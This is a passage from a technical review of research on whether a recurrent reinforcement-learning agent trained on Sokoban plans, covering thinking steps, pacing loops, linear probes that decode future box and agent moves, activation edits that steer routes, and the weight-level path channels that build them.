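The DRC did better than the networks with some built-in structure for planning. But the two next-best networks have no memory, so an agent can solve most unfiltered levels without carrying information from one move to the next. The LSTM without a grid did poorly, which suggests that much of the DRC's success comes from having a memory that matches the layout of the board.

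To test how much data the DRC needs, Guez and colleagues trained it on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 different levels. With 10,000 levels, the success rate of DRC(3,3) was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels. For DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick, the gap was 33.5 points. The larger network had the smaller gap, even though larger networks usually have more capacity to memorise.

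Agents trained on boards with four boxes were also tested on boards of the same size with up to seven. With seven boxes, the performance of DRC(3,3) fell by 3.5 per cent and that of DRC(1,1) by 18.5 per cent. In an earlier test of the same kind, the performance of the I2A agent fell by 34 per cent.

These results make it unlikely that the DRC has memorised solutions. They are weaker evidence of planning, because a convolutional network applies what it learns about one part of the board everywhere else, and a good local rule will still work on a new layout or with more boxes. DRC(1,1) is also convolutional but generalised much worse, so the additional layers and ticks do help, though they could equally be producing better rules or better plans.

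### More time to think

Thinking steps test more directly how the agent uses computation. At the start of a level, the researchers override the agent's actions so that it stays still for several steps. The board doesn't change, so the network receives no new information, but each step gives it three more ticks. Guez and colleagues found that up to ten thinking steps raised the DRC's success on medium levels by about 5 per cent. The extra steps didn't help an LSTM without a grid.

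Other groups have reproduced this with their own networks. Bush and colleagues found that their agent solved more medium and hard levels when given up to five thinking steps. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) with 1.29 million weights for 2 billion steps, and found that six thinking steps raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7 percentage points, from about 77 to 81 per cent.

That figure is a net gain. Of all levels, the agent solved 6.9 per cent only with the thinking steps and 2.2 per cent only without them. It solved another 19 per cent both times but earned more reward after thinking, usually a sign of a shorter route, and 5 per cent both times but earned less.

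The benefit of extra thinking steps peaked at around six steps and had declined slightly by 16. A search program that keeps the best plan it has found should rarely do worse with more time, so the decline is evidence against the simplest account of the DRC, that it runs this kind of search. The decline may be partly because the network rarely sees the same board many times in a row during training. The effect of thinking steps also varied between levels when Taufeeque and colleagues modified the network to play on larger boards. The network solved one difficult level only when it had 128 thinking steps, but it solved another with up to 16 and failed it with 32 or more.

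Most of the benefit from thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million training steps, less than 4 per cent of the total. After that, the benefit kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned better heuristics for medium levels and so no longer needed the thinking steps. Thinking steps could also help on fewer medium levels, because the agent's success rate without them rose from 48 per cent after 100 million training steps to 77 per cent at the end.

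### Which levels benefit

Levels that the agent could solve only with thinking steps tended to have longer optimal solutions. They were also often levels where acting hastily leads to failure. On levels that it solved with six thinking steps but not without any, the agent put its first box on a target about four steps earlier on average when it had no thinking steps than when it had six.

In one of these levels, the agent without thinking time pushed a box, C, one square to the right. Then, while moving box A towards its target, it cut box B off from its own. With six thinking steps, it put A in place first, then B, then C. The additional ticks must have changed which moves the agent chose. Merely preventing it from moving for six steps can't explain the difference, because the board was unchanged when the wait ended and the agent could have made the same push then.

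Taufeeque and colleagues also compared the agent with A*, a standard search algorithm. A* repeatedly picks the most promising position it has found so far and finds every position one move away, which is called expanding a node. It measures how promising a position is by adding the number of moves made so far to an estimate of the number remaining. Here the estimate was the sum of each box's distance to its nearest target, ignoring walls. The number of nodes that A* expands measures how much searching a level requires.

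If the DRC searched like A*, it should need more thinking steps on levels where A* expands more nodes, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no clear relationship. Node count, the best available measure of search effort, therefore fails to predict when the agent benefits from extra thinking time, whereas solution length predicts it to some extent. The DRC may still be searching, because different levels would be difficult for a search that worked backwards from the targets or had a better estimate of the remaining distance.

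### Pacing

Without thinking steps, the agent sometimes walks in a loop and returns to its starting square without touching a box, which leaves the board unchanged. In the version of the game that Taufeeque and colleagues used, each step carries a penalty of 0.1 points, so the agent loses 0.6 points in a six-step loop. The loop also delays later rewards, which training discounts by 3 per cent per step. A 10-point bonus that is 30 steps away counts as 4.0 points, and a six-step delay reduces this to 3.3.

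Taufeeque and colleagues propose that the agent paces to gain time for computation. Walking in a loop gives the network as many extra ticks as standing still would, and it can't make the level unsolvable. Pacing is worth the extra steps if it raises the chance of completing the level enough.

The researchers recorded 13,702 loops on medium levels, counting overlapping loops as one. Most began in the first five steps, when a bad push could make the level unsolvable and the agent had had little time to compute. When they gave the agent six thinking steps at the start of each level, about 75 per cent of these early loops disappeared.

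In a second test, when the agent was about to begin a loop of N steps, they made it stand still for N steps instead. It then went at least N steps without starting a loop in 82.4 per cent of cases, compared with 98.8 per cent after a real loop. This result alone is modest evidence, because loops are uncommon and nearly any disturbance at that moment might have prevented one. Stronger evidence is that in at least 60 per cent of levels, the agent made exactly the same moves after standing still as after walking the loop, for at least 30 steps, the median length of a solution in the training levels. In these cases, the loop's only lasting effect seems to have been the time it took.

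The agent may use the extra time that loops give it without having learned to loop for that purpose. A network that hasn't yet settled on what to do may simply drift until it has, and giving it time to stand still would prevent that just as well. Taufeeque and colleagues reply that training would probably have removed the loops if they did harm, because their ResNet, which plays worse overall, almost never loops. But the ResNet has no memory, so it would respond to the same board in the same way and loop for the rest of the episode. Training therefore pushes much harder against loops in the ResNet than in a DRC, which would lose only a few tenths of a point by looping.

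Retraining the network with a no-move action that carries a smaller penalty than moving could distinguish between the two explanations. An agent that has learned to gain time should switch to this action, whereas an agent that is merely unsettled has no particular reason to stand still.

Reward can teach an agent to take extra time only if that time is already useful. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) concludes that agents learn to spend a step changing their internal state, instead of acting on the world, only if their initial policy already contains better behaviour that the change can bring out. The benefit from thinking steps rose early in the DRC's training, so the DRC met a similar condition for most of that training.

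### The case for learned heuristics

Bush and colleagues ask whether such behaviour shows planning or only complex learned heuristics, which are rules of thumb that usually lead to good moves. A heuristic can also need time. Suppose a network marks every square from which a box could still reach a target. It starts by marking the targets, and on each tick it also marks any square from which one push would take a box to a marked square. The agent's rule is to push the nearest box towards the nearest target, but never onto an unmarked square.

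Thinking steps would help this agent because the marks need time to spread. They would help most on levels where boxes have far to go, and would stop helping once the marks had covered the board. The agent would also work on new layouts and with seven boxes. Early in a level it might walk back and forth because no push would look safe yet. But it would never represent a sequence of moves, let alone compare two sequences. The marks carry some information about the consequences of a push, so the border between heuristics and planning isn't sharp, but this agent clearly has no plan, which the first of the three conditions for planning requires.

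A rule this simple wouldn't be enough to solve 99 per cent of unfiltered levels, because it ignores how boxes block each other. But a large network could combine many such rules, and adding more of them can explain almost any result on a given set of levels.

Taufeeque and colleagues give two arguments against one version of this explanation, in which extra ticks help only because information needs time to cross the board. The DRC's whole-board summary already gives information a shortcut, and their ResNet plays worse even though it can combine information over a much larger area in a single pass. They call this weak evidence. The shortcut may also matter less than they suggest, because Guez and colleagues found that a DRC without it learned more slowly at first but eventually performed just as well.

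Guez and colleagues see no good reason to deny that a network plans if it has learned from examples to imitate a planner almost perfectly. That is reasonable if the aim is to describe how well an agent plays. But to predict what an agent will do in situations unlike its training, or to find out what it is trying to achieve, researchers have to distinguish between agents that make the same moves for different reasons.

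Even an agent's mistakes may not reveal whether it is planning. On one training level, the agent that Taufeeque and colleagues studied pushes a box onto a target, removes it, pushes a second box onto the same target, and keeps swapping them. A thorough search would reject this because it never completes the level. But the error could come from either a heuristic that sends every box to its nearest target or a planner that works out a route for each box separately.

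## Decoding future moves from the hidden state

In a DRC's memory, each square of the board has its own patch, so Bush and colleagues looked for the agent's plan square by square. They guessed that each patch would record two facts about the rest of the episode:

- the direction in which the agent will be moving when it next enters the square (the agent label)
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square (the box label)

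Each label is "up", "down", "left", "right" or "never". An agent that enters a square from below is moving up, so the agent label is "up".

Take a 3-by-3 board with no inner walls. The agent is in the middle of the left column, a box is in the centre, and the target is in the top right corner. The agent moves right, which pushes the box into the right column. It then moves down and right to get below the box, and finally moves up, which pushes the box onto the target. Before the first move, the labels are as follows, with the agent label before the slash and the box label after it:

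| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | never / never | never / never | never / never |
| Middle | never / never | right / right | up / up |
| Bottom | never / never | down / never | right / never |

After the first move, both labels for the centre square become "never", because the agent won't go back there and no box will leave it again. The other labels stay the same.

The labels give directions but don't indicate when the agent will follow them. As Bush and colleagues point out, even a full set of labels may not show which of several routes the agent will take first. This may be why their probes that predicted the agent's action a given number of steps ahead did poorly, even with 10,240 weights.

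### How well the probes work

The agent had trained for 250 million steps and solved 97.3 per cent of ordinary levels it had not seen. Bush and colleagues ran it for 3,000 episodes and saved each layer's cell state after the last tick of every move, which gave about 107,000 board positions for training the probes. Another 1,000 episodes on new levels gave about 26,000 positions for testing.

Their smaller probe reads only the 32 cell-state numbers for the square in question. It needs one weight per number for each of the five labels, or 160 in total. The larger probe also reads the eight surrounding squares and has 1,440 weights. These are the macro F1 scores, out of 100:

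| Label and probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, one square | 80 | 86 | 85 | 23 |
| Agent, 3 by 3 squares | 88 | 89 | 90 | 46 |
| Box, one square | 87 | 93 | 87 | 25 |
| Box, 3 by 3 squares | 94 | 95 | 94 | 52 |

A probe on one square of the raw board receives only that square's contents, such as a wall, box or target, and no information about the surrounding squares. In the tests it predicted only "never" or "right", and most of its score came from "never".

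Giving the probe the surrounding squares as well roughly doubles its score on the raw board, but adds at most 8 points on the network's activations. If the information about a square were spread over neighbouring patches, a single-patch probe would miss most of it. The network therefore seems to store each square's labels mainly in that square's own patch.

The one-square probes were moderately worse at predicting how the agent would leave a square than how it would enter it. This fits the rules of the game, in which the agent pushes a box by moving onto the box's square. Predicting only whether the agent would enter a square again was just slightly easier than also predicting the direction, which suggests that the network encodes directions as well as which squares to visit.

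The comparison with the raw board shows that the network's activations contain the result of tracing a route around distant walls, which a weighted sum of nine squares can't do. The comparison doesn't show how much a more powerful decoder could predict from the board alone.

### Watching a plan form

Bush and colleagues tested how the decoded plans change by giving the agent five thinking steps at the start of 1,000 episodes and applying the one-square probes after each of the 15 ticks. The scores for both labels rose in all three layers. The board didn't change during these steps, so the improvement must have come from computation that the network carried forward in its hidden state.

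The score measures how well the decoded plan matches what the agent later does, although Bush and colleagues treat it as a measure of the plan's quality. A bad plan would score 100 if the agent followed it exactly. The rising score shows the network settling on a course of action, but we would need other evidence to show that this course is better.

In a set of hand-built levels, the agent starts next to a box, with a target just beyond it at the mouth of a corridor. Pushing the box onto that target earns a point but seals the corridor, which has another box and target at its far end. Without thinking steps, the agent solved at least half of the levels with a corridor 2 squares long. It needed two thinking steps to solve at least half when the corridor was 10 squares long, and three when it was 14.

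In the examples with the longest corridor, the decoded plan at first includes the disastrous push. During the thinking steps, a path extends backward from the far end of the corridor. Once the path reaches the entrance, the plan changes and the agent pushes the first box out of the way. A heuristic that spreads "safe" marks across the board would also take longer with a longer corridor, but its marks would show only which squares are safe for a box. The probes instead decode a connected path for the agent.

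Bush and colleagues also drew the decoded box labels as arrows and watched routes appear on other hand-built levels. Some routes grew forwards from a box, and others grew backwards from a target until they reached a box or met a route coming the other way. Several routes could grow during the same tick.

Some routes also changed after they had formed. In one level, the network's first route took a box down a corridor, where the box would have blocked the agent from getting behind it for the next push. Over the following ticks, a longer route replaced this one. In another level, two boxes were heading for the same target. One couldn't reach any other target, and the network rerouted the other. Bush and colleagues take such changes as signs that the agent evaluates its plans.

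These observations are qualitative. The researchers show five examples of each pattern, on levels they designed to make the routes easy to see, so the examples don't reveal how common each pattern is. A learned rule of thumb could also produce the changes of route.

Bush and colleagues then changed levels while the agent was playing. When they blocked a planned route with a new wall, the network found another route in all five examples. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it switched to the shortcut in three examples and kept the longer route in two. They suggest that the network may mark some routes as complete and stop working on them. If so, the old route persisted in the hidden state, which couldn't happen in a network that planned from scratch at every move.

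### Plans and thinking time during training

If the decoded plans explain why thinking steps help, the plans and the benefit should appear at about the same point in training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent after every million training steps for the first 50 million. For each copy, they trained new probes and counted how many more of 1,000 medium levels it solved with five thinking steps than without them.

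The two measures were strongly correlated. The agent reliably benefited from thinking steps only once the probes could decode both labels well. The benefit was also larger in copies whose decoded plans improved more between the first and last of the 15 ticks. This last result matches the proposed explanation more closely because it concerns what happens during the thinking steps.

However, all these copies come from a single training run, and many abilities improve during the first 50 million steps, so any two of them would be correlated, as memory and reward were in the T-maze agents of Lambrechts and colleagues. The labels also change during training, because they depend on what each copy does. An early copy may score poorly because its behaviour is erratic and hard to predict, whatever its hidden state contains. A better test would be to train several agents that learn at different speeds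 and check whether plans and the benefit from thinking appear together in each agent, whether early or late.

### Fifty steps ahead

Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on their own DRC and got F1 scores of 86.4 for box directions and 72.3 for agent directions. These scores aren't directly comparable with those of Bush and colleagues, because Taufeeque and colleagues' probes read all three layers at once, their levels were harder, and they left out the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming. They also labeled agent directions by how the agent leaves a square, which is harder to decode in Bush and colleagues' network too.

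The box probe could predict at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps before they happened. This figure covers only moves that the agent went on to make. The F1 score also penalises the probe for predicting moves that the agent never made.

The hidden state also contains some information about order. A probe predicting which box the agent would push next scored 74.2, and one predicting which target it would fill next scored 54.3.

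Taufeeque and colleagues also used the box probe to test their proposal that the agent paces in loops to gain time for computation. If it does, its plan should be poor when a loop begins and should improve quickly during the loop. They compared steps in loops with steps at the same point in other episodes:

| | In loops | Outside loops |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score at the start | 51.1 | 68.1 |
| Improvement in F1 per step (points) | 0.96 | 0.60 |
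| Growth in plan per step (squares) | 2.03 | 1.37 |

The low starting score is good evidence that loops begin when the plan is unsettled. The faster improvement is harder to interpret, because a plan that scores 51 has more room to improve than one that scores 68. A fairer comparison would use steps outside loops where the plan was equally poor.

The agent also doesn't seem to clearly represent that it is pacing. A probe for whether the agent was in a loop scored only 31.0, while always answering "yes" scored 12.8.

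### Objectives in a much larger game

Researchers had decoded future events several years earlier from OpenAI Five, a recurrent agent that played Dota 2. In this video game, two teams of five characters try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI Five used an LSTM to control each character. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), it won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 public online games.

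Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained decoders to predict events such as the destruction of a tower from the LSTM's hidden state. The decoder's target at step t was

y_t = max(γ · y_{t+1}, x_t), with γ = 1 − 1/900

where x_t is 1 if the event happens on the next step and 0 otherwise. The target is therefore 1 just before an event and smaller the further away the event is. A step lasts about 0.13 seconds, so an event a minute away gives a target of about 0.6.

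The agent trained on 34-second slices of play, too short to show whether a tower will fall in a minute. At the end of each slice, the researchers used the decoder's own prediction in place of the unseen future. Reinforcement learning often trains value estimates in the same way.

The decoders could predict objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In a match against the world champions, they predicted that the team would attack the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to attack them. In another match, they predicted an attack on a tower inside the enemy base. When an enemy character arrived to defend the tower, the prediction disappeared.

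Raiman and colleagues regard these results as evidence of planning, but the same method also predicted the other team's objectives. In 1,000 games of self-play, predictions of the agent's own objectives were best after about 10,000 updates to the agent, while predictions of the enemy's objectives were still improving after 56,000. The enemy's next target can't be part of the agent's own plan. Other decoders predicted when a character would die, which presumably wasn't part of the plan either. The hidden state clearly supports forecasts, so the predictions of the team's own attacks could also be forecasts rather than readouts of a plan.

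The decoders were also nonlinear networks, so they could have done some of the predicting themselves. Raiman and colleagues compared hidden states from different points in training, but they didn't train a decoder on the raw observations or edit the hidden state.

### A plan or a forecast

The accuracy with which a probe decodes future moves can't by itself distinguish a plan from a forecast, because both can match the agent's behaviour perfectly. A forecast is information about what the agent will do, while a plan also helps determine it. For example, if a robot vacuum cleaner always goes round a room clockwise and its memory records the last corner it passed, a probe could decode its next ten turns, although the robot is only following a habit.

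In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) compared four kinds of agent trained on Sokoban, some with explicit plans and some without. They trained a separate network to predict each agent's next five moves and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. For MuZero, which searches a learned model, the prediction network was right 40 per cent of the time when it was given only the board and the agent's current action, and 87 per cent of the time when it was also given the line of play that MuZero had explored most.

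Adding a DRC's internal activations improved predictions only moderately, as did adding those of a feedforward agent that Chung and colleagues classed as non-planning. They suggest that the activations may contain a plan, or may simply describe the board in a form that the prediction network can learn from more easily. The similar gain for the feedforward agent makes the second explanation hard to dismiss. But their DRC had trained for only 25 million steps, a tenth as many as the one Bush and colleagues studied, so its activations may not yet have contained much of a plan.

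Chung and colleagues predicted the DRC and the feedforward agent best by simulating them, without using their activations. They trained a model of the game, ran the agent's policy in it for five steps and gave the result to the prediction network. When the model was accurate, these predictions were even better than those made from explicit plans for the agents that had them. An agent's behaviour can therefore be almost completely predictable even if it has no plan.

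A one-square linear probe can't work out future moves itself, because a weighted sum of 32 numbers can't simulate the game. If such a probe can decode a distant push, the network has already computed it, but may not have carried the result over from earlier moves. Taufeeque and colleagues got an F1 score of 84.5 for box directions from their ResNet, which has no memory. The improvement in decoding while the board stays the same is stronger evidence that a DRC carries its plan forward.

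Bush and colleagues also ran their DRC on boards without the agent, so there was no behaviour to forecast. The decoded arrows still formed routes from boxes to targets, though in some levels these routes later disappeared. This suggests that the network computes where boxes should go, rather than only forecasting its own behaviour. The result is not conclusive, because a network that had learned to forecast might produce its usual kind of output even when there was nothing to forecast.

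Forecasting the agent's moves could also help the network estimate value, which depends on how many steps the agent will take and how many boxes it will place. Taufeeque and colleagues found that linear probes reading a whole layer explained 97.7 to 99.7 per cent of the variance in the network's value estimate. They suspect that the probes do this by indirectly counting the squares the agent will step on. Training could therefore put the agent's future route into the hidden state even if the policy never used it. In that case, editing the representation of the route should change the value estimate but not the agent's moves.

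## Changing the decoded plan and watching the agent

Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. each edited the decoded route in their own DRC, which changed the agent's moves. But their results for the agent's own movements seem to conflict, with one group's edits working more than 90% of the time and the other's less than 10%.

### A short route and a long one

Bush and colleagues drew levels that the agent can solve in two similar ways, one shorter than the other. In the first set, all the boxes and targets are in one part of the board, and the agent can walk there by a short path or a long one. In the second set, three boxes are already next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by a short route or a long one. They drew 25 levels for each set, then rotated and reflected them to make 200 per set. Without any edits, the agent takes the short route.

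To send it the long way, they added the weights of their one-square probes to the cell state:

g′ = g + w_k

Here g is the cell state at one square and w_k is the list of weights for label k. Each edit had two parts:

- On the squares of the short route, they added the weights for "never" at every step of the episode.
- On one square of the long route, they added the weights for the direction that leads along it. For agent routes, this was the first square of the long path, and they stopped once the agent had stepped on it. For box routes, it was the box's starting square, and they stopped once the agent had pushed the box off it.

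They edited one layer at a time and counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. They repeated everything with five separately trained probes and with five sets of random vectors of about the same length. These are the average success rates, in per cent:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent route, trained probes | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent route, random vectors | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
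| Box route, trained probes | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box route, random vectors | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The five trained probes gave nearly identical results, with standard deviations of at most 2.4 points. Results for the random vectors varied far more. For agent routes in layer 3, they averaged 27.8 with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one of the five random sets must have sent the agent the long way in more than two thirds of the levels. The random vectors probably had this effect because they were also added to every square of the short route at every step, and any disruption to those squares may divert the agent to the only other route. The box routes in layer 3 are the most convincing result, since random vectors almost never worked there.

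The decoded plans changed too. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the plan after four steps follows the long route, although they had added a direction to only one of its squares. The network seems to have filled in the rest of the route itself.

Bush and colleagues also varied the edit, and success fell when they made the vectors much weaker or much stronger. Adding directions to two or three squares of the long route raised success when the vectors were weak but lowered it when they were strong, probably because strong vectors were already pushing the activations outside their normal range. Leaving out the "never" vectors also lowered success, much more for agent routes than for box routes. They suggest that the network plans the agent's path largely by avoiding certain squares, and relies less on avoidance when planning box routes.

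### Solving levels the agent normally fails

A disturbance can easily cause a detour, but it is less likely to make an agent solve a level it normally fails. Bush and colleagues tested this on 200 more corridor levels like those described earlier, where pushing the first box onto the nearby target seals the corridor. The agent makes this mistake and fails all 200 without thinking steps, but solves the vast majority when given enough of them.

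The researchers tried to replace the thinking steps with an edit. One version added a direction to the square at the entrance to the corridor, as if the agent already planned to walk in. Another added a direction to the first box's square, as if the agent planned to push the box out of the way. A third did both. They repeated each edit at every tick until the agent moved the box.

The edits made the agent solve levels that it otherwise failed, but the results depended on the layer. In layer 2, editing the agent's path was highly successful, while editing the box's route did no better than adding random vectors. In layer 3, the box edit worked much better than the path edit. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between its plans in layer 2 or on the way to layer 3, so a change to the agent's path in layer 3 would come too late to affect the box's route.

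The path edit is especially informative because it does not alter the box's square. It marks a square the agent will enter later, and the agent changes what it does with the box now. This is hard to explain if the edited activations encode only the next move.

The edits might instead help by delaying the fatal push. Any delay gives the network more ticks, and extra ticks are enough to solve most of these levels. Random vectors control for this only if they delay the push as often as the trained vectors do. A better comparison would be an unedited agent that has to wait for the same number of steps.

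### Editing single squares in hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues tested their probes on the hard Boxoban levels, at time steps taken from ordinary play. They edited only the square that the box or the agent currently occupied, using the adaptive edit introduced earlier, which raises the probe's score to α:

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h · p)

Suppose a square's hidden state is h = (1, 1), the probe for "up" is p = (3, 4) and α is 30. The score is 3 + 4 = 7, which is 23 below α, and ‖p‖² is 9 + 16 = 25. The edit therefore adds 23/25 of p, or (2.76, 3.68), which gives h′ = (3.76, 4.68). The new score is 3 × 3.76 + 4 × 4.68 = 30.

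Adding p outright, as Bush and colleagues did, would give (4, 5) and a score of 32, which is almost the same. But adding p always raises the score by 25, wherever it starts:

| Hidden state | Score before | Score after adding p | Score after adaptive edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 7 | 32 | 30 |
| (6, 3) | 30 | 55 | 30 |
| (−4, −2) | −20 | 5 | 30 |

A fixed addition can thus be too strong on one board and too weak on another. This may matter little in a set of similar handmade levels, but Taufeeque and colleagues report needing the adaptive edit to see effects in hard levels. They also set the scores for the other four labels to zero, so that a strong "never" or "right" couldn't outweigh the new "up". For each probe, they chose the α with the largest effect, which was 30 for box directions and 10 for agent directions.

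They measured the average effect as the percentage of edits that changed the agent's behaviour as intended. They also measured the best case by trying all three alternative directions in each situation and counting a success if at least one worked without trapping a box in an obvious way.

| Edited variable | Probe's F1 score | Average effect (%) | Best case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
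| Agent direction | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box to push | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The box result is stronger than 49.3 per cent may sound, because an edit that changes the direction of a push often has to change several of the agent's moves as well. An agent standing beside a box can push it in only one direction and must walk round it to push it any other way.

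The table also shows that a probe's accuracy poorly predicts the effect of an edit. The next box to push is slightly easier to decode than the agent's direction, but editing either one has little effect.

The average covers 24,000 data points and the best case 8,000, which fits three edits per situation. If so, there were about 148 successful box edits per 100 situations, spread over 82 or 83 of them. Where box edits worked, they typically worked in about two of the three directions. For agent directions, there were about 21 successes per 100 situations, spread over about 21 of them, so a situation almost never had more than one direction that worked. We would expect this if an agent-direction edit can change the agent's choice only when the agent already has another attractive move.

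### Why the agent-direction results differ

In Bush and colleagues' agent-route levels, the agent chooses between two paths while walking freely, and either path leads to a solution. In hard levels, the agent is often pushing a box, and many of the alternative moves are bad. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that the network's record of the agent's direction affects the next move only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Their scoring included the steps when the agent was pushing one.

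A small experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues supports this explanation. They built a level with one box beside a target and two equally good paths for the agent. Without edits, the agent went right for three steps, turned back and took the left path. When they edited the agent's directions on the first step, it kept to the path they chose. Agent-direction edits can therefore work in their network too, at least when the agent has no reason to prefer one path.

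The number of edited squares also matters. Bush and colleagues put "never" on every square of the short path, and their success in changing the agent's route depended heavily on this. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the direction on one square and left the rest of the planned path unchanged. Both results suggest that changing the direction on one square, without blocking the old path, only weakly influences where the agent walks.

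The edits also lasted for different lengths of time. Bush and colleagues renewed the "never" vectors at every step, so the network had little chance to restore the short path. Taufeeque and colleagues scored individual time steps.

Finally, the two groups defined success differently. In the handmade levels, the agent makes one main choice between two routes, and random vectors produce the desired route about 30 per cent of the time. In the hard levels, the agent must make a particular move at an arbitrary moment. The handmade levels are stricter in one respect, since the agent must also solve the level.

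The low score is partly due to the probe itself. Taufeeque and colleagues report that the probes give some weight to channels that are merely correlated with the plan. When they edited the relevant channels directly, the best-case score for agent directions rose from 20.7 to 53.2 per cent, but the score for boxes barely changed.

So the two papers don't contradict each other, but they don't show how much each difference contributes. Running the single-square edit in the handmade levels would help separate the effects of these differences, and so would rescoring the hard levels using only the steps when the agent is walking freely.

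Finding an edit that works can be harder than finding a variable to decode. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave groups of AI research agents a trained Sokoban player and asked whether it plans, without telling them what Bush and colleagues had found. The groups rediscovered 8.33 of 11 findings on average. They could usually decode similar variables but struggled to use them to steer the player.

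### When the agent resists an edit

Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent often abandons a poor plan once they stop enforcing it. On a nearly empty board, they edited the box directions for the first four steps, and the agent followed them. When they stopped editing on the fifth step, the agent worked out a simpler route and took it.

The agent also tends to refuse pushes that would trap a box. For example, it won't push a box against a wall if the box would later have to leave the wall to reach its target. These refusals count as failures in the average score, which is one reason the best-case score is so much higher.

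We would expect both kinds of resistance from an agent that checks where its plan leads. It accepts a detour, which adds a few steps, but resists a push that would lose the level. However, Taufeeque and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation. They edited only one square, so the surrounding squares still held parts of the old plan, and the contradiction may have made the network malfunction.

On the empty board, leftover pieces of the old plan probably don't fully explain the agent's behavior, because four redirected steps had changed the position and the network needed at least a partly new route. But the network could compute a new route without comparing it with the old one. A network that constantly builds paths between boxes and targets would find a reasonable route from wherever the box ended up. It could also avoid a push that would trap the box because of a learned rule against pushing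 boxes against walls that have no free target.

### Guiding the agent and evaluating the plan

The third condition for planning is that plans guide the agent's actions. The edits provide good evidence of this for box routes. Two groups with separately trained networks changed the decoded directions in different ways, and the agents pushed boxes differently as a result. Changing a forecast that only helped the network estimate value wouldn't have this effect.

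The evidence about the agent's own path is more limited. The direction the agent leaves its current square is just its next move, so an edit there can't show that the agent is following a plan for later moves. The stronger evidence comes from edits Bush and colleagues made to squares further ahead, in levels they designed for the purpose.

These success rates also don't measure how much the agent normally relies on its plan. Copies of the route in unedited layers can weaken an edit's effect, and tuning the edit's strength can exaggerate it.

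It is still unclear whether the agent meets the second condition, that it evaluates its plans by predicting their consequences. The path edit at the mouth of the corridor comes closest to testing this, because changing the agent's later path altered an earlier push. The network may have predicted that the push would block the path, or it may have learned never to push a box onto a square it has marked for walking through, which would produce the same behaviour without a prediction.

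Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a more direct sign of evaluation by training probes to read the network's value estimate from individual squares. These probes explained between 41.0 and 79.2 per cent of the variance, depending on the layer. But the researchers found no sign in the readings that different plans had different values. This is one reason they conclude, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search.

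To test by intervention whether the network evaluates its plans, researchers would have to edit its estimate of where a route leads, leave the route itself unchanged, and see whether the network abandons it. They would first have to find where the network computes such an estimate, if it computes one at all.

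## The planning procedure read from the weights

Editing a decoded route can show that the agent follows it, but not how the network built it. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for the route-building procedure in the weights of the DRC that the 2024 study had probed. They describe part of a procedure in which the network extends routes from boxes and targets, pulls them back from dead ends, and selects among competing routes. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026 under the title *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

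### Path channels

Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels in the DRC's three layers by hand and sorted them into groups:

| Group | Channels | What they mark |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which a box will move in one direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will move in one direction |
| Combined paths | 29 | Future moves in several directions at once |
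| Next action, local | 4 | The agent's next move, at its own square |
| Next action, pooled | 4 | The agent's next move, across the whole board |
| Entities | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Unclear |

The first three groups are the 59 path channels. If a box is going to move right along a row and then down, a "box right" channel is active along the row and a "box down" channel is active from the corner onwards. The pattern is hard to see in the raw activations because some channels have negative values at active squares and many are shifted by a square or two relative to the board.

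To check the labels, the researchers used linear regression to predict each channel's activations from the current board and the agent's future moves. The average correlation was 0.66 for box channels, 0.51 for agent channels and 0.48 for combined channels. With only the current board as input, the correlations were 0.21, 0.13 and 0.23. For the unlabelled channels, adding future moves raised the correlation from 0.16 to 0.40, so some of the plan is probably outside the 59 path channels.

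The box and agent channels also divide into short-term channels, which cover roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term channels, which cover steps 10 to 50. The network needs both when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. Suppose the first box will move right from the square and the second will later move down from it. The long-term "down" channel is active there well in advance, but the short-term "right" channel inhibits the short-term "down" channel. After the first box moves, this inhibition ends and the long-term channel switches the short-term one on. The hidden state thus contains some information about timing, which the probe labels left out.

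Another set of weights turns box routes into agent moves. The agent has to stand on the square above a box to push it down, so some of these weights copy activity from "box down" to "agent down" and shift it up by one square. The agent channels then build a path from the agent to the box. The four local next-action channels pick out the move at the agent's current square, and the four pooled channels spread it across the board, where the output network uses it.

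### How the network builds a route

Kernels are the small grids of weights that a convolutional layer applies around every square. The DRC's encoder is linear, so Taufeeque and colleagues could combine its weights with those of the next layer into single 9-by-9 kernels. The combined kernels start the routes by activating squares leading away from each box and squares leading up to each target, in the matching direction channels.

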